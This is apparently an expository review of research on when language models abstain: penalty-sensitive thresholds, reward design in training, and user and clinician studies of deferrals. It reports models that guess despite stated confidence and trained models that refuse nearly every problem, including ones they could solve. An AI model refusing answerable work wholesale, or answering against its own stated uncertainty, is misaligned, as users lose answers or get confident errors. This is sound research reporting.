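
Under Chow's rule, the confidence a system needs before it answers should rise with the penalty for an error. A language model that decides for itself when to abstain can follow this rule only if its decisions change with that penalty. Researchers have tested whether they do by stating the penalty in the prompt and by training models with rewards that include it.

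### Stating the price in the prompt

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under a stated scoring rule. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models were not trained on this rule. They also reported their confidence in each answer.

If a model's confidence c is accurate, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ on average. This is above zero when c exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the best policy is to answer above these levels:

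| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

At a penalty of 100, an answer given with 90% confidence loses 9.1 points on average.

The ten models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3 Next in its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek V3.2 with and without reasoning. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

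Abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose, and the models still answered almost every question at penalties where they should have declined most of them. On GPQA at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 68%, far too low to justify answering, yet its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of questions.

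The next table shows scores for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score | Score with an outside threshold on stated confidence |
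|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the correct threshold from outside helped every model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their uncertainty but don't use the estimate when deciding whether to answer. The last column supports only part of this conclusion. The models did fail to act on their stated confidence, but that confidence was also much too high, so even with the outside threshold all ten did worse than a system that never answers.

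The prompt may also have encouraged answering, since it asked for the model's "best answer". But adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough made almost no difference.

### Tests that found more movement, and less

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) got a different result with larger models. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with stated thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below a system that always abstains.

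This prompt stated the confidence needed to answer, whereas Wang and colleagues left the models to work it out. This difference may not matter much, because Kalai and colleagues report similar performance in a small trial that stated penalties instead. The models given this prompt were also stronger than most of those in the earlier test, though newer models have since surpassed them.

The strength of the model does seem to matter. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used the same wording on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered the average rate by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered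 abstention by only 0.8 points.

Abstention was already so common that it could not rise much further. But four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. Moon also showed the 12 versions their own answers, told them how likely each answer was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means the threshold had no effect on their decisions and 1 means their decisions matched it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, yet the threshold barely affected their abstentions on ordinary questions.

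Rewarding abstention can have more effect than penalizing errors. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. With an error penalty of λ, an abstention reward of a raises the confidence needed to justify answering to (a + λ)/(1 + λ), here 70%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moved this ideal threshold to 99.4%, but the error rate among answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the abstention reward to 40 instead cut that error rate to 28.5%. With that reward, abstaining scores higher than a correct answer, so the model should have stopped answering altogether.

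An abstention in response to a prompt about high stakes may therefore reflect the mention of abstaining more than the stakes.

### How rewards set a threshold

Ordinary tests give developers a reason to prefer models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is an earlier paper by the group behind the SimpleQA test. It made this argument, which Kalai and colleagues develop. Most popular tests count an abstention as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

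Suppose a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 20% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 68 right and 32 wrong on average. If it declines them, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Guessing scores higher on accuracy alone, by 68 to 60, but declining scores higher when each error loses a point, by 60 to 36.

Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5 mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each test question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty for a wrong answer.

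Developers can also put the price into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. With rewards of +1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. Answering pays if p is above one half. With a penalty of k for a wrong answer, the threshold is k/(1 + k), just as with a penalty in the prompt:

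| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| +1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| +0.15 | 0 | −0.85 | 85% |

The last row is from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which notes that such a rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

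*TruthRL* (2025) trains a model with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If eight attempts produce two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.25, so an abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The incentive switches when right and wrong answers are equally common, which is the 50% threshold.

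This also suggests how training can get stuck. If all eight responses are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so comparing them does not move the model back towards answering, even on questions it could get right.

### Better answers or better abstentions?

To separate better answers from better abstentions, Zhang and colleagues derive an identity that relates a trained model's selective risk to the model it started from:

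selective risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate at full coverage, and c is the coverage after training. A is the number of answers that changed from wrong to right, minus the number that changed from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is rejection precision, measured on the starting model's answers.

The model in the background section declined 200 of 1,000 questions, with r₀ = 0.2, c = 0.8, A = 0 and D = 0.6. The identity gives an error rate of 0.25 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.10, which matches the 10% found by counting. In the variant where the model declined at random but training corrected a net 80 answers, A = 80/800 = 0.1 and D = 0.2, so the identity gives 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.10. The error rates are equal, but the values of A and D distinguish the two cases.

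Zhang and colleagues applied the identity to models trained with the TruthRL reward. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They compared each trained model with its starting model at *matched coverage*, withholding the starting model's least confident answers until both models answered the same share of questions.

*Semantic entropy* was the strongest outside score in this comparison. The method has the model answer each question ten more times, then groups the answers by meaning. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The system withholds its answer when the entropy is high.

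| Method | Average rejection precision | Average gain from better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to abstain | 84.3% | 5.1 points |
| Outside selection by semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| Outside selection by the model's rating of its own answer | 74.8% | 0 |
| Outside selection by the average log-probability of the answer's words | 59.5% | 0 |

(The gains for outside selection are exactly zero in theory. The measured ones were at most 0.04 points, because of small variations between runs.)

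Solving the identity for the starting error rate gives an average of about 55%, which is the baseline for these figures. Against that baseline, the trained models and semantic entropy both picked out errors well, while log-probability did little better than chance. Comparing training only with log-probability would therefore have made training appear to improve abstention by a large amount.

The trained models had a lower average error rate than semantic entropy, 26.9% against 31.3%. This advantage came entirely from better answers, since the trained models were, if anything, slightly worse at choosing which questions to decline.

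The 84.3% also describes the starting model's errors, not the trained model's. Training may have taught the model the answers to some questions that it now declines, and nobody can count these questions because the model gives no answers to check.

If the benefit comes from better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a separate score to decide when the model abstains. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS. When the score came from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, TAPS had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average at matched coverage, and it had the lower rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from the one reasoning model, where TAPS's error rate was 5 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher on average.

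Training for accuracy sometimes made a model's own confidence scores less useful, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. Refitting the classifier after training mostly prevented this.

### Models that settle at one answer rate

A developer who wants a more cautious model might simply change the reward. With +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, an abstention reward of a sets the threshold at (1 + a)/2. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with different values of a, and the coverages below include their worst case:

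| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage: Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA | Coverage: Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 72.7% | 45.5% |

Tripling the threshold changed coverage by about one point for Qwen. For Llama, coverage moved in the wrong direction. Coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

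In another series of runs, the models answered nearly everything when an abstention earned −1, the same as an error. Coverage dropped abruptly when the reward for abstaining rose to −0.9, although at that reward a model should abstain only when its answer has less than a 5% chance of being right. Raising the reward further had little or inconsistent effect. The threshold implied by the reward therefore poorly describes when the trained models in these experiments abstained.

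Pan and colleagues tried to make the incentive to abstain depend on the question. Their method, TIAR, computes the share p of right answers among a model's attempts at a question and adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for abstaining on it. This further encourages abstention if most attempts fail and further discourages it if most succeed. They describe the ordinary reward's fixed threshold of 50% as a weakness, but TIAR keeps that threshold and only strengthens the incentive on either side of it, because the extra term is positive exactly when p is below one half, where the ordinary reward already favors abstaining.

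Pan and colleagues measured abstention F1, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few others. By this measure, TIAR beat the ordinary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, with a single training run for each method.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on prompts that stated a threshold of either 50% or 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a looser threshold that wasn't used in training. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions at looser thresholds: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the share answered at the 75% threshold rose from 5% to 93%.

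*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, training the model to rank its answers by confidence and leaving abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states its confidence. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one an equal penalty, and the size depends on where the stated confidence ranks in the batch. In a batch of six answers, the reward or penalty is 2.45 for the most confident answer and 0.17 for the least confident. The model therefore does best when it reserves high confidence for right answers.

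These weights come from the area under the risk-coverage curve, so training improves the trade-off between risk and coverage at all coverage levels at once, and the designer picks a threshold afterwards. Luo and colleagues report that this method gives a better trade-off than training for accuracy alone, or for accuracy and calibration, including on tasks outside the training data. Since the model never abstains during training, it can't learn to abstain too often.

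### Giving up partway through

Reasoning models can also abandon an answer before finishing it. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a model's internal activity at each step and estimate the chance that the final answer would be right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention a fixed reward r. The model stops as soon as the estimate falls below r.

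The test used OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems. Qwen2.5 solved 43% of the problems when it had to finish every attempt. When the system abandoned 90% of attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best of the other methods. For the weaker model Phi-3, accuracy rose from 16% to 64%, compared with 34% for the other methods.

We can infer little about the abandoned attempts from high accuracy on the answers. If Qwen solved 43% overall and 91% of the tenth it completed, it would have solved about 38% of the attempts it gave up. The rejection precision, or the share of abandoned attempts that would have failed, was 62%, close to the 63% possible with a perfect ranking at this abstention rate. The system was good at choosing which attempts to abandon, but it abandoned far more than would have failed.

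An abstention of this kind also reflects only one attempt. The model may take a wrong turn on a problem it usually solves, and Davidov and colleagues argue that its path is often hard to predict from the prompt alone. Treating an early stop as a property of the problem would therefore mean calling some problems hard because of one bad attempt.

### The same abstention under different rewards

Suppose developers train two copies of a model, one with a penalty of 1 for errors and the other with a penalty of 9. Both copies estimate their chance of being right exactly and choose whichever of answering or abstaining has the higher expected reward. On a question with an 80% chance of a right answer, the first copy answers and the second abstains. The first abstains only when its answer would more likely be wrong than right, but the second also abstains when its answer has almost a 90% chance of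 being right. A user who sees only "I don't know" can't tell whether the answer would probably have been wrong.

In practice, training can produce a model whose refusals no longer depend on the question at all. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, where it initially got about 70% of its answers right. At that accuracy, answering everything and declining everything score the same on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.34. Below that penalty, the trained model kept answering. At four times that penalty, it declined at least 99% of problems, including every one that the original model had solved in all eight tries.

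The threshold at that penalty is about 90%, so the model should have kept answering most of those easy problems. It behaved as if it had compared its average accuracy with the threshold and made one decision for the whole set. Its abstentions reflect the penalty used in training and give almost no information about the problem.

The reward can also change how well an abstention indicates that a question has no answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. When the reward did not penalize refusing an answerable question, the model was best at refusing unanswerable ones, but it also refused many more answerable ones, and its accuracy on those fell sharply. Penalizing these mistaken refusals restored much of the accuracy. Without the penalty, the model scores higher on a test made up only of unanswerable questions, but each of its refusals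 is weaker evidence that the question has no answer.

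## Studies of people: what users conclude when the model declines

When a model declines an input, the input usually goes to a person. Researchers often estimate beforehand how well the person and the model will do together by collecting answers from people and the model separately, then counting the model's answer where it is confident and the person's answer elsewhere. Retrospective clinical tests of referral use this method. It assumes that learning the model abstained doesn't change the person's decision.

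Suppose a model answers 80% of scans and gets 95% of those right, while doctors working alone get 62% of the other scans right. The estimated accuracy for the team is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 62% = 88.4%. If the doctors get only 55% of the declined scans right once they know the model declined them, the true figure is 87%. The total hardly changes, but the doctors now get 45% of the declined scans wrong instead of 38%. The estimate also can't show whether they have started to miss disease or to see it where there is none.

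### A trial with 259 clinicians

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians had to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure, and which treatments to give. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. The researchers wrote 45 cases from real hospital records, each with a history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to determine the correct diagnoses.

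Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's score for every condition, and 134 to see the scores with unreliable ones removed. In place of a removed score, the screen showed the message "the model defers to you". Before clinicians in the second group saw this message, they had to pick its meaning from three options. The correct option was that the model may or may not believe that the patient has the condition, and the clinician should make their own assessment.

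The researchers, not an algorithm, used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. They included some correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate a system that sometimes abstains needlessly. Rejection precision, the share of withheld predictions that were wrong, was therefore about 89%, higher than the averages Zhang and colleagues found with real confidence scores. The trial tests how people react to well-placed abstentions, not whether a model can place them well.

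The table covers only those 28 predictions and uses the figures from the paper's 2026 revision. It shows missed treatments as a share of the conditions that needed treatment, and unneeded treatments as a share of those that didn't.

| | No AI | Prediction shown (mostly wrong) | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
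| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of both diagnosis and treatment. When the system withheld them, diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its level without AI. Treatment accuracy regained less than half of what it had lost, although the remaining difference from accuracy without AI was not statistically significant.

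The clearest change was in missed treatments. Clinicians left 31 of every 100 conditions that needed treatment untreated without AI and 42 when the model abstained, a statistically significant increase. They gave unneeded treatment about equally often either way. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this could be due to chance. An estimate based on clinicians working alone would have been nearly right about diagnostic accuracy but would have underestimated missed treatments.

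The increase in missed treatments seemed to depend on experience with decision-support tools. Missed treatments barely rose, from 35% to 37%, among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool at work, but rose from 30% to 43% among the other 181. The comparison was exploratory, without a significance test, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Missed diagnoses rose in both groups, by five points among the experienced clinicians and eight among the rest. Length of medical training made little difference to missed treatments, which rose by about ten points among physicians and by about the same amount among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

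Clinicians also rated the difficulty of each case on a scale from 1 ("not at all difficult") to 4. The average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown, and 1.27 when the model abstained on part of the case. Jabbour and colleagues had expected an increase because clinicians might conclude that the model had struggled. The increase was small, and the confidence intervals with and without abstention overlap slightly.

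Clinicians who took an abstention as a sign of difficulty had some reason to, because the conditions that were hard for this model tended to be harder for clinicians too. Without AI, clinicians made the correct treatment decision for 62% of the conditions on which the model mostly failed, and for 76% of the others. The ratings hardly reflect this, since they stayed near the bottom of the scale for cases in which clinicians got more than a third of these treatment decisions wrong.

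### Limits of the comparison

Every clinician saw the three cases without AI first, which weakens the comparison with no AI. The study randomized only whether clinicians saw all predictions or saw abstentions, and these two groups missed treatments at almost the same rate (41% and 42%). Wrong predictions may have caused the increase in missed treatments in one group and abstentions in the other, but something that affected both groups, such as tiredness towards the end of a 20-minute survey, could also have contributed. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

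The model could also abstain on one diagnosis while giving scores for others in the same patient. A clinician might see a high score for heart failure and "the model defers to you" for pneumonia, so the scores shown could influence the decision about pneumonia. The result may not apply to a system that declines the whole case.

The cases were written descriptions in an online survey, so the clinicians couldn't examine anyone or order another test, and their answers didn't affect any patient's care. Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate in a real hospital, which could change how much they rely on a model.

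### Why clinicians might treat less

Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations for the missed diagnoses and treatments, but tested none of them:

- Clinicians may read the missing score as a sign that the condition is absent. The comprehension check should have prevented an outright misunderstanding. But someone can pick the right definition from a list and still feel that a model would have spoken up about a serious condition.
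- The conditions with visible scores may come to mind more easily, so that clinicians give less thought to the one without a score.
- The abstention may make a case seem harder and lead clinicians to reason more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The difficulty ratings fit the first step of this explanation, but the researchers didn't examine whether clinicians who gave higher ratings missed more.

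Caution is another possibility, since a clinician who is less sure of a diagnosis may hold back a treatment that has side effects.

The table allows a rough check of some of these explanations. If clinicians took silence as a negative finding, or became more cautious, they should have said "yes" less often to every condition, which would raise misses and lower false alarms. The diagnoses fit this pattern, with misses up by seven points and false alarms down by seven. For treatments, misses rose by 11 points but unneeded treatments stayed level, which doesn't fit. However, the confidence interval for unneeded treatments under abstention runs from 19% to 68%, so there could still have been a sizeable fall.

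To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the message while the cases stay the same.

### Changing only the message

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, did vary the message, though for a different task. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Many of the animals were distant or well camouflaged. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which the AI had declined, but the researchers didn't reveal this. They attached one of four messages to each photograph:

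| Information given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.4% |
| Both | about 58.9% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that the paper reports.)

People's accuracy rose by 3.5 points when they learned that the AI had deferred, and fell when they saw its prediction. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. When it was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 50.6% with the other messages. Its correct predictions helped less than its wrong ones hurt, probably because people already tended to agree with the AI when it was right.

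Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the model's deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They didn't test this, and they recommend recording how long people take. They also doubt that the result will hold for other datasets, tasks and levels of expertise.

In both this experiment and the clinical trial, people did better when the system hid its wrong predictions than when it showed them. Telling people that the system had abstained also seemed to affect their decisions. It improved accuracy on the photographs, but clinicians missed more treatments after being told.

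The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments have different baselines. Bondi and colleagues' participants had already practised with the AI, so they knew about it even when a photograph came without a message. Their experiment therefore compares one message with another and doesn't show how an abstention differs from having no AI. Jabbour and colleagues included cases without AI but tested only one wording. Bondi and colleagues also analysed overall accuracy, which can rise even if people overlook more animals, as long as false alarms fall by more. Their participants saw either a prediction or nothing, whereas clinicians saw scores for some conditions and not for others.

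Before the researchers selected a balanced set of photographs, the AI's predictions were right for 97.8% of the photographs it answered and 57.7% of those it declined. The AI was therefore far more likely to be wrong about the photographs it declined, although it would still have been right about most of them.

People also struggled with the photographs the AI got wrong. When shown no message or only the deferral message, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, so they did about as well as chance where the AI most needed help.

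### When a suggestion is better than silence

In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) studied inputs that people already found ambiguous. The task was to decide whether a phrase came from a description of a laptop or a jacket. "Quality is most important to me no matter what brand" could apply to either. They used the ten phrases that earlier volunteers had most often marked as unsure, and 20 clear ones.

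A simulated program gave correct suggestions for all the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, it gave 108 participants correct suggestions, wrong suggestions or none, depending on their group. Participants correctly labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases when given correct suggestions, 69% when given none and 42% when given wrong ones. About half of those who received suggestions said the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

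These figures imply a threshold for abstaining. If a share p of the suggestions is correct, participants' expected accuracy is 76% × p + 42% × (1 − p), which exceeds 69% only when p is above about 79%. On a two-way choice, showing suggestions that are right 70% of the time would therefore make participants less accurate than showing none, even though the suggestions are slightly more accurate than people's own labels. This assumes that people would react to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions as they did to each kind separately.

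Papenmeier and colleagues had no group that worked without the program, so they can't say whether participants acted as if they had no program when it declined to answer. They found no significant difference in how competent or trustworthy participants considered the three versions of the program. But with only about 36 people in each group, they could have missed a modest loss of trust.

### What people infer about the answers they do get

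A user who sees a system decline some questions could reasonably trust its other answers more. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this. They had 599 people rate a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions, of which the chatbot refused none, two or four.

Participants thought the chatbot was less confident when it refused than when it answered. But they rated its answers as equally accurate whether or not it refused other questions. So they took a refusal as information about that question alone, and didn't infer that the chatbot answered only when it was sure.

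They were right in this experiment, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions and half of the chatbot's answers were false however often it refused. The study therefore can't show whether people would notice if a chatbot's refusals did remove its errors.

Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Giving a short reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such ratings could reward guessing, as tests that score only accuracy already do.

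People who use a system for their own work may be more patient. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an AI tool for policy and development research that declines when it lacks evidence. Most users in the study welcomed this as honesty, and one called "I don't know" half of the answer. Another said that after enough such replies, "I'm just going to go and use Google". The sources that user finds there might be less reliable than the tool.

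Abstentions can also affect whether people follow later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with help from an AI. For some participants, the AI replied "No advice available" to two randomly chosen questions. The researchers had told these participants that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help.

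On the last two questions, everyone received good advice. Participants who rated their own financial skills highly accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier, and 38.2% if it hadn't. Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower after abstentions (68.1% against 73.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of earlier abstentions on acceptance was significantly more positive for those who rated their skills highly than for the others.

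The self-rated experts didn't report more confidence in the AI's advice after abstentions, so nothing suggests they thought it had become more selective. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that fewer recommendations meant less mental effort, but they estimate that this explains only about 2.3 of the 15 points. They also measured later advice, not how well people decided the questions on which the AI had abstained.

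Instead of declining, a system can answer and add that the answer may be wrong. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. The answer can still mislead people, as the wrong predictions did in the clinical trial.

A more specific message than a bare abstention could tell users what to do next. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, point out that an abstention alone may mean either that more information would help or that a clinician should take over. They had three language models choose between diagnosing, requesting one more piece of evidence and handing over the case. They did not test how people would respond. Given identical evidence, the three models did not all make the same choice in 137 of 200 tests. When Qwen 3.8 27B already had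 all the available evidence, it still requested more in half of the cases. A clinician who followed that request would be looking for information that the record didn't contain.

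## Records of systems in use: the missing outcomes of declined inputs

When a hospital uses a selective predictor, later tests gradually show which of its answers were right. If the system declined a scan, the patient may eventually get a firm diagnosis, but there is no answer to compare with it.

Suppose a hospital's system received 10,000 scans last year, answered 8,000 and got 7,200 of those right. Its coverage was 80% and its selective accuracy 90%. If all 2,000 withheld answers were wrong, full-coverage accuracy would be 72% and rejection precision 100%. If they were all right, full-coverage accuracy would be 92% and rejection precision zero. The hospital's records fit both cases and everything in between, so the hospital can't tell from them how many errors the system prevented by declining, or whether it only gave the doctors 2,000 more scans to read.

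(Answered inputs can have gaps too. A patient whom the system clears may never have the test that would expose a mistake.)

### Abstentions as missing data

Statisticians face a similar problem when some people don't reply to a survey. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) applies methods for handling such missing replies to abstention, to estimate the score a classifier would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain. When the score is accuracy, this is full-coverage accuracy, and rejection precision follows by subtraction. If the hospital's system would have got 8,000 of the 10,000 scans right, and 7,200 of those were among its answers, then it would have got 800 of the 2,000 declined scans right and 1,200 wrong. Its rejection precision would be 60%.

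One of their examples is a buyer comparing two image-recognition services. Each has a free version that declines some images and a paid version that answers them all. The buyer wants to know how good the paid versions are, but sees only the free versions' answers.

The estimate is possible under two conditions. One is that the scores are *missing at random*, meaning that once the input is known, whether the system declined it gives no further information about whether the hidden answer was right. A finished classifier tested on new data meets this condition, because its decision to decline depends only on the input and perhaps a random draw, not on the correct label, which it was never given. The condition can fail if the test cases were also in the training data, or if the auditor has only part of the input, such as the scan without the medical history that the system used.

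The other condition, *positivity*, requires every input to have at least a minimum chance of being answered. Answered inputs can then stand in for similar ones that the system declined.

Suppose a classifier receives 100 inputs, 50 easy and 50 hard. It answers all the easy ones correctly. It would get 80% of the hard ones right, but it declines 40 of them at random, so it answers 10 and gets 8 right. Its selective accuracy is 58 out of 60, or 97%. Each hard input it answers represents five hard inputs, so the estimated number of right answers at full coverage is 50 + 5 × 8 = 90 out of 100.

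Choe and colleagues compare this classifier with a second one that declines in the same way but would be right on only 60% of the hard inputs. The second classifier's full-coverage accuracy is 80%, compared with 90% for the first, so a buyer who may need the hidden answers should prefer the first. But someone who wants abstentions to indicate errors should prefer the second, because its rejection precision is 40% instead of 20%.

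In real data, the auditor has to estimate both how likely the system is to decline each input and how well it would do on it. The method that Choe and colleagues recommend predicts a score for every input, then corrects the predictions using the answered inputs, with more weight on those the system usually declines:

estimate = average of [m(x) + a × (s − m(x))/(1 − q(x))]

Here m(x) is the predicted score, q(x) is the estimated chance of abstention, s is the observed score, and a is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it declined. An error in either m(x) or q(x) has little effect on the result if the other is accurate.

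In 1,000 simulated comparisons of two classifiers, this method's 95% interval missed the true difference 5% of the time, as it should, when flexible models supplied the two estimates. Intervals based on the predicted scores alone missed it 91% of the time. With simple linear models, both kinds of interval missed it every time, because the classifiers declined inputs near a boundary and a linear model can't represent that pattern.

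### Why a fixed threshold breaks the method

Most selective predictors use a fixed confidence threshold, which violates positivity. If the threshold is 85%, the system declines every scan on which its confidence is 70%. No answered scans of that kind exist to represent the declined ones, and the formula would have to divide by zero.

Extrapolating from the inputs a system answers to those it declines can mislead an auditor. Choe and colleagues point out that a classifier can perform arbitrarily badly on inputs it always declines without any effect on the data an auditor sees. For example, if a system is right on 98% of scans at the highest confidence and 90% just above the threshold, an auditor might estimate about 75% below it. But the scans below the threshold may come mostly from a faulty machine, and the system may get nearly all of them wrong.

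In one of their tests on CIFAR-100 photographs, the method gave the right result despite a fixed threshold. They compared two systems that used the same classifier with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, so the true difference was zero, and the interval included zero. They explain that the two systems declined similar images and that their hidden answers to those images had similar average scores. They could check this only because they had the hidden answers.

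The paper also describes a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. If a company counts only the crashes that happen while the system is driving, handovers like these improve its safety record. The handovers don't show what the system would have done if it had kept control.

Choe and colleagues argue that this problem needs a change in policy, because better statistics can't recover answers that nobody sees. They propose that regulators require vendors to reveal the hidden answer for an agreed share of declined inputs.

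### Auditing 5% of declined inputs

Suppose the hospital and its vendor agree to sample 5% of the 2,000 declined scans. A computer picks 100 at random, and the vendor reveals the system's answers to them. Specialists then establish the correct diagnoses and find that 60 of the 100 answers were wrong.

The estimated rejection precision is 60%. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 50% and 70%. The error rate on answered scans is only 10%, so an abstention clearly marks a raised chance of error in this system. The audit also narrows the range for full-coverage accuracy from 72–92% to about 78–82%.

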